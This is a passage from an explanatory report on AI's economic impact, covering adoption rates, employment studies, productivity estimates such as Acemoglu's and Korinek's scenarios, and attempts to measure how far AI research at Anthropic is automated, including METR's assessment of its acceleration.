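New firms can avoid much of the reorganisation by designing their work around AI from the start. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. If these firms take customers from older ones, AI's share of the work can grow even if no older firm changes its methods.

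The strength of this case depends on what made electrification slow. AI should spread much faster if the main obstacle was buildings and machines, but its advantage is smaller if the obstacle was persuading people to change how they work together. An AI agent can draft a hospital's new procedure for ordering drugs, but someone at the hospital must still approve it and accept responsibility for mistakes.

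So far AI seems to be spreading faster than electric motors did. The log-odds of generative AI's share of US work hours rose by about 0.32 a year from November 2024 to May 2026, while the log-odds of electricity's share of factory power rose by about 0.15 a year between 1900 and 1920. If AI's pace continued with no ceiling on adoption, AI would assist half of all work hours by late 2034, compared with about 2044 at the electric motor's pace. The AI trend rests on only two survey results, and having a chatbot open for an hour may change work much less than giving a machine its own motor did.

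### Effects on jobs so far

Most executives say AI has not yet changed their firms much. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had affected their employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok.

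The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The average productivity gain is less than 0.5% a year, which would be hard to notice in national statistics, though US executives expect a total gain of 2.25%. US employees, asked the same question, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know their firms' plans, but they may not foresee losing business to a rival that uses AI better, and even those who use AI average only about 1.5 hours a week.

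Payroll records show a clearer change among young workers. The August 2026 edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

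Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Most of the rest of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than more of them leaving. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

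Earlier editions used a more complex method and gave gaps of 13% to 16%. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in eleven months. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

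*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees.

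These two results are compatible, because an effect on a small group may barely change the average. If a fifth of graduates had highly exposed degrees and their employment rate fell by 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only one point. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant rise in a wider measure that includes people who aren't looking for work but say they want a job.

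*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs faster. This agrees with the payroll evidence of weak hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory, by contrast, found almost no change in the unemployment gap up to early 2026, although they used a different measure of exposure and had less recent data.

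Two other studies found no clear effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys about chatbot use with official records of pay and hours. Their study covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024 and found no significant effect on either, according to Digital Applied (2026). Measuring actual use avoids guessing which occupations AI has reached, but the results cover only one country and chatbots much weaker than today's AI agents. In the United States, the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations also hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival.

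Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence as inconclusive, partly because most studies compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. Anything else that affects office jobs differently from manual jobs, such as the end of a hiring boom, can then look like an effect of AI. There is fairly strong evidence that hiring of young people has slowed in exposed occupations, but the evidence that AI caused the slowdown is weaker. None of these studies finds job losses across the economy.

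### Growth, productivity and the labour share in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). This is well above the economists' forecast of 2.5%, but it covers a single quarter, while their forecast is an average over five years. Strong consumer spending contributed to the growth. So did AI, since the government had revised the figure upwards partly because of business investment in the AI build-out. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody benefits from the AI that runs in it.

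Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all income earned from production in the country. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 that the share falls below half. This measure is lower than the usual labour share of about 60%, partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. Automation by AI would push the share down, but so would higher profit margins or growth in industries that employ few people, and the share alone can't show which of these caused the fall.

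Output per hour is a more direct sign of AI's effect on work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that its year-over-year growth was 2.1% in the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Growth has not surged, although the J-curve could be hiding some gains.

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) shows that workers' own estimates of the share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If workers had used all the extra time to produce more, AI would have added about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. The true figure could be lower, since people may overestimate the time they save or not spend it working. It could also be higher, because the survey misses work that AI does without a worker present and improvements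 in quality.

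## Calculating the effect on output, wages and jobs

To estimate AI's effect on the economy, a forecaster needs to know what share of work involves AI, how much AI saves on each task, and how much the economy spends on those tasks.

### The basic calculation

Suppose an economy spends $100 on producing its output, of which $60 goes on wages. Firms start using AI for 10% of the work, measured by pay, so it affects $6 of costs. If AI cuts the cost of that work by a third, firms save $2 and can produce the same output for $98. Total factor productivity rises by about 2%:

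productivity gain ≈ share of tasks done with AI × saving on each task × labour's share of costs

Korinek and colleagues split the share of tasks into exposure (*m*) and adoption (*d*). With *a* for the saving and *s* for labour's share of costs, the formula becomes:

Δ ln TFP ≈ *s* × *m* × *d* × *a*

The left side is the change in the natural logarithm of total factor productivity, which for small changes is almost the same as the percentage change. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one part of an economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of costs. It is less accurate for large savings, because these change how much of each task firms buy.

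The result is a one-off rise in the level of productivity. A 2% gain spread over ten years adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Growth then falls back unless AI keeps improving or spreading. Jones and Tonetti also point out that a firm that switches as soon as a machine costs the same as a worker saves nothing at first. The firm gains later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates.

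### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It multiplies four numbers:

- 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. This is the computer vision result of Svanberg and colleagues. It leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
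- AI saves 27% of labour costs on each task, the average from early trials with call centre staff and people doing writing tasks.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Productivity therefore rises by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

### Why other estimates are higher

The 23% is the easiest number to dispute because it is for computer vision, not language models. Without it, the same calculation gives 3.1%. The OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024) replaces it with forecasts of adoption and reports that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. Output per worker rises more because workers also get more equipment, so comparing one study's total factor productivity with another's output per worker exaggerates the disagreement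 between them.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to the G7 countries, modelling slow, medium and fast adoption. They estimate that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the most exposed countries. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a later study of 65 US industries, estimates a gain in total factor productivity of up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

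Higher exposure raises the estimate too, but not always by much. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, about twice Acemoglu's share, but forecasts a productivity gain of only 1.5% by 2035. In its forecast, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and mostly disappears once adoption stops rising.

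Economists can get very different results from Acemoglu's formula. Aghion and Bunel, in *What AI means for growth and jobs*, chose their inputs from a wider set of studies and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their other method, in *AI and Growth* (2024), assumes that AI will resemble past technological revolutions and gives 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Anthropic estimated the savings from records of how people use Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) compares this estimate with Acemoglu's and finds that both cover just under a fifth of the wage bill. Anthropic's estimate is far higher, at 1.8 points a year, partly because its economists did not test profitability separately. They reasoned that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. Allowing for tasks at which Claude fails, or for new bottlenecks elsewhere in the work, lowers the estimate to between 0.7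 and 1.2 points.

The highest figure is from Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, who also drops the profitability test and assumes that AI keeps improving. In an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, those with AI earned 81% more per minute at a fixed rate per task. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by another 8%. Five more years at that pace would bring the productivity gain to 175%:

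0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 0.20

Merali therefore forecasts a 20% rise in productivity over ten years. But the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Work that is 175% more productive takes 64% less time, and using 64% gives a rise of about 7%. Using the natural logarithm of the gain, which accounts for firms buying more of what has become cheaper, gives about 11%. The experiment may also overstate the gain for ordinary office work, since its tasks took 26 minutes on average and AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software.

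Acemoglu's formula also leaves out any effect of AI on research and development, which is the main objection in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*.

### A model with capital, wages and unemployment

Korinek and colleagues start from the same formula but also work out what happens to investment, pay and jobs up to 2030. Their model has five main features.

Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI makes an assisted worker's task 10% cheaper, firms buy only about 5% more of it, so they need fewer workers for it. With an elasticity above 1, they would need more workers.

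*Capital takes time to build.* When the price of renting machines, buildings and computers rises by 1%, the amount available rises by 3%. The researchers consider this a fairly large response for such a short period, but companies can build data centres in a year or two with money from around the world.

*Workers belong to two groups.* The researchers call management, professional, sales and office occupations cognitive. These occupations employ 62.4% of workers, and AI directly affects tasks only in these occupations. It affects all other workers, such as electricians and cooks, indirectly.

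*Wages adjust slowly.* When AI reduces demand for cognitive workers, their pay falls each year by about half the remaining gap to the level at which firms would employ them all. Until then, firms lay some of them off.

*Changing occupation is hard.* In normal times, searching for a job in the other group of occupations is 17% as effective as searching in a worker's own group. The researchers lower this to 8% in their substantial scenario and 4% in their extreme one.

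The next table shows the inputs that determine the size of AI's effect. The gains are natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.45 means that firms get 57% more work for the same cost.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Exposure × adoption | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task (log) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

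The 14% is the average observed exposure measured by Massenkoff and McCrory. The 10% is based on Census surveys. It is lower than the share of firms using AI because most of those firms use it for only a few tasks. The starting gains are based on field trials and are about a quarter of the gain suggested by conversations with Claude. All the 2030 values are assumptions.

The scenarios also differ in how AI affects workers. Automation accounts for 50% of AI use in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial and 90% in the extreme. For every four tasks that AI automates, two new tasks for people appear in the modest scenario, one in the substantial and none in the extreme.

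The modest scenario may already be too low. In it, AI takes part in 4% of work in 2030, but US workers reported using generative AI for 6.3% of their hours in May 2026. Hours and tasks are different measures, but Anthropic acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario understated what the data show.

### From productivity to output

With a labour share of 60%, the basic formula gives these productivity gains by 2030:

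- *Modest:* 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.7%
- *Substantial:* 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%
- *Extreme:* 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 14.4%

The full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. GDP rises by more than twice as much, to 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% above its level without AI.

Most of the difference comes from investment. When AI automates a task, capital does work that people used to do, so firms want more computers and other equipment. In the substantial scenario, the economy has 13.8% more capital than it would without AI. Capital earns about 42% of income on average over the period, so the extra capital adds about 5.4 percentage points to output. Adding the 3.1 points from productivity and subtracting about half a point for higher unemployment gives about 8%. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger, which adds more to output than the productivity gain does.

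| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
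| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

### Who gains and who loses

Wages rise by less than output because demand for capital pushes up its price, so the owners of capital receive part of the gain. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 2.1% higher than without AI, but it would be 5.6% higher if investors supplied all the capital firms wanted at the old price. The labour share falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

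Workers benefit when AI can't do their tasks, because their work becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, developers can start more projects and will compete for builders. Former office workers can't quickly become builders, so builders' pay rises.

In the extreme scenario, these gains and losses almost cancel out for workers as a whole. Labour gets 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger than it would be without AI. That equals 59.8% of the economy without AI, almost exactly the share labour would have received there. Total pay is 31% lower in cognitive occupations and higher by nearly the same amount of money in other occupations. Capital income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost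 income.

### What US adults expect

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from routine business e-mails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also answered questions about how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation. They were not asked for economic forecasts.

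The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers converted to an exposure of 44%. The median answers to the other questions were 40% adoption, a time saving of about a third, automation for about half of AI use, and a job search of about eight months. Respondents disagreed widely about time savings, with 49% expecting AI to at least halve the time for a suitable task and about 30% expecting it to save none.

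The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP is 8.6% higher than without AI, growth reaches 5.3% a year and unemployment is 4.6%, all close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranges from 3% to 19%.

These results depend heavily on the list of eight tasks. Respondents in cognitive occupations typically expected AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work, measured by tasks on the list, but only 27% of their own work, measured in hours. Using 27% would lower exposure from 44% to 17%, which is below the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the basic formula would give a productivity gain of 1.8% instead of 4.6%.

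People also expect less growth when asked about it directly. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast was average growth of 2.4% a year up to 2030, whereas a GDP gain of 8.6% implies about 3.6% a year. Either people don't connect their views of AI to the economy, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

### Which inputs matter most

The basic formula multiplies exposure, adoption and the gain per task, so raising several at once has a larger effect than the separate increases added together. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives a productivity gain of 3.2%. Using the extreme scenario's value for exposure alone raises this to 5.4%, for adoption alone to 4.9%, and for the gain per task alone to 5.8%. Changing all three together gives 14.4%, compared with 9.5% if the separate increases were added. The extreme scenario therefore requires AI to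 become more capable, spread quickly and save much more on each task, all by 2030.

The elasticity between tasks has less effect on productivity over this period, because AI still does a limited share of the work. In the substantial scenario, raising the elasticity from 0 to 1.5 increases the productivity gain from about 2.7% to 3.7%. In the extreme scenario, the gain increases from about 11% to 18%, and the difference would keep growing as AI took on more tasks.

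Wages depend heavily on how much the supply of capital grows when its price rises. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI and the average wage is 9.7% higher, assuming that a 1% rise in the price of capital brings 3% more of it. If the same rise brought only 1% more capital, GDP would be 21% higher and the average wage 9.2% lower. With unlimited capital at the old price, the average wage would be 30% higher.

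How fast wages adjust mainly determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, their pay is 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay is 2.8% higher, but 24% of them are unemployed. GDP differs much less, at 37% above its level without AI with flexible wages and 29% above it with rigid wages.

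Workers can lose income even when AI raises GDP substantially. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's exposure, adoption and gain per task with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job searches. They also assumed that capital was scarce. GDP was 7.2% higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income was lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP without AI. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain in GDP.

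### What the model leaves out

The model calculates how much the economy can produce, but not whether people would buy it. The Fortune article *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that workers who lose their income normally spend less, which could cause further job losses. The model also leaves out government policy, recessions, financial crises and the extra demand from building data centres, which could raise growth in the short run.

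It also treats everyone within a group of occupations alike. A displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas real workers who change occupation often take a large pay cut. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether the extreme scenario is realistic or just a thought experiment. Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth over the next decade. They note that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, and that the same rate would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. Moll says such growth would require AI to automate research and spread much faster than past technologies, people to keep spending on what AI makes cheap, and enough demand for all the extra output. It would also require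 that no major cyber incidents damage trust and investment. This argument is stronger against forecasts of lasting explosive growth than against the extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15.4% only in the final year.

Other omissions could make the results too low. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI never takes over physical work, which is the main reason the researchers stop at 2030. Exposure and adoption also follow smooth curves, which rules out sudden jumps. Faster research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030 in every scenario, partly because new ideas don't lead to better AI in the model.

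## Measuring how far AI research is automated and dating the rest

Korinek and colleagues' model largely leaves out AI's effect on its own development. How much that omission matters depends on how much AI research AI already does and when it could do the rest. Researchers often express AI's help as *uplift*, meaning how many times as much work a researcher or laboratory gets done in the same time with AI as without it. An uplift of 2 means twice as much work.

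*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It counts writing code as part of designing experiments, but coding is worth treating separately because AI has advanced furthest there. Evidence on the other steps is thinner. In one experiment the paper cites, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks. AI can also draw charts and find patterns across experiments, but there is little data on how well it monitors a large training run and steps in when something fails.

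Anthropic has tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing which project to start is harder to test than choosing the next step within one, because the result may take months to appear.

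### Why faster coding overstates faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours without AI, including 40 hours of writing code. The table shows what happens if AI makes coding ten times faster, and if it also makes all the other steps twice as fast.

| Step | Hours without AI | Coding ten times faster | Other steps also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | 10 | 10 | 5 |
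| Designing experiments | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Writing code | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Running and debugging | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Interpreting results | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | 100 | 64 | 34 |
| **Speed-up** | – | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

The general formula is known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that work gets. With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 10, the overall speedup is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. Even instant coding would give a speedup of only about 1.7, because the other 60 hours remain. To finish the whole project ten times faster, the laboratory would have to speed up the other steps tenfold as well.

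Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. If people need ten extra hours to review AI-written code, the project takes 74 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.35. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. METR's Thomas Kwa examined Anthropic's report of a roughly eightfold rise in code output in the second quarter of 2026. If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could not have raised code output nearly that much. In the 100-hour example, the limit would be 1.7 times as much code. Researchers must therefore be writing code they would once have skipped, such as extra tests or quick trials of doubtful ideas. That code is probably worth less per line than what they wrote before, so an eightfold rise in code doesn't mean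 eight times as much research. But the extra code may have some value, and a quick trial can replace hours of discussion about whether an idea is promising, so the true speed-up could be higher than the formula gives.

The share of code written by AI has the same weakness as the amount of code. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. A person may still have decided what to build, described it in detail and rejected several attempts. The share also can't rise much above 90%, so it will be of little use for measuring further progress.

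### Trials and surveys

A controlled trial measures uplift more directly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used AI tools from early 2025, so its result is out of date. METR began a follow-up to see how much had changed, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably makes the measured speed-up too low (METR, 2026). Suppose AI would save half of all developers 50% of their time and the other half 10%. If everyone in the first group refuses to join, the measured saving is 10%, while the true average is 30%.

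METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Bowley (2026) warns in *METR's developer productivity research* against posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain.

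Surveys avoid these problems because they don't require anyone to give up AI, but they depend on people judging their own uplift, and the developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced. A researcher who makes charts five times faster and then makes five times as many has a speed-up of 5 on that task, but the extra charts may add little value. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, and says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

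Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that staff may stop reporting the gain from automating a task once they no longer think of that task as part of their job.

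### Benchmarks, work led by AI and computing power

Benchmarks are easy to rerun on each new model, but most of those for AI research test software engineering. Like the tests of professional work, they are also tidier than real projects. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also note that models may have seen the answers in training, and that the best models soon score close to the maximum. They recommend comparing AI alone with teams of people and AI, because if the teams do better, people are still contributing something.

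Anthropic has tried to measure automation in its own work, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents and the company's use of computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got the figure for research. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely by itself.

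By August, Claude *led* 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least *collaborated* on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude rates its own role in the research, so a consistent error in how it judges its work would affect the whole index. Written records also miss research that people do in their heads or in conversation. The ratings measure who did the work rather than how much faster it went. The index can therefore rise without research getting any faster, because a person's checking can use up all the time saved, as with contract review.

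Computing power is harder to misjudge because companies already meter it. As AI takes over research, a company should use more of its computing power to run AI for its own staff. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose 100-fold, which means it started at 1% or less. AI didn't necessarily do 100 times as much useful work, because newer agents run for longer and use more computing power on each task.

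Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest two related measures, the share of research spending that goes to computing power and the number of human researchers. Both are ambiguous. A company may buy more chips to train a bigger model, whether people or AI do the research. It may also hire more researchers as automation advances, because partial automation can make workers more valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish measures closer to the results of research, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also ask how much companies spend on staff, data, experiments and running AI for research. Without these figures, outsiders have to infer AI's contribution from how fast models improve.

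### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

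METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

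Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Including newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation.

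Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Anthropic, however, credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

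Readers can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Published numbers therefore provide part of the evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but readers largely have to take METR's word that AI caused most of the speedup.

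### What a doubling implies for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the work researchers get done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation uses *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Suppose that half of past growth in effective compute came from computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall growth to double:

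0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Other factors may explain part of the speed-up, so she allows for algorithms improving only two to three times as fast, which gives a labour uplift of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve.

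The two figures are close, but neither is strong evidence for the other. Staff estimates have the problems described above, and Cotra's result changes greatly with its inputs. For example, if overall progress had sped up by 1.4 times, which is the figure for all developers' models, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast. The required uplift would then be only about 3.2, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

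An uplift of ten is also hard to reconcile with the record of how work is divided between Claude and people. By Amdahl's law, at least 90% of the original work would have to become much faster. If Claude did 26% of it instantly, people would still have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible if AI helps a lot with work it does not lead, or if researchers have changed their methods so much that the old mix of tasks no longer applies. Otherwise, the true uplift is lower than ten.

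### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, meeting the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

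Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Given this uncertainty, "about 2" would have been a fairer description than "not yet 2".

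In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate of past progress.

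Anthropic's index of AI-led work has no comparable threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the companies publishing such measures have not proposed levels at which they would limit automation.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses such measurements to forecast dates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, starting with the *Automated Coder*. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The company would still need people to choose research questions, so this milestone is well short of fully automated AI research.

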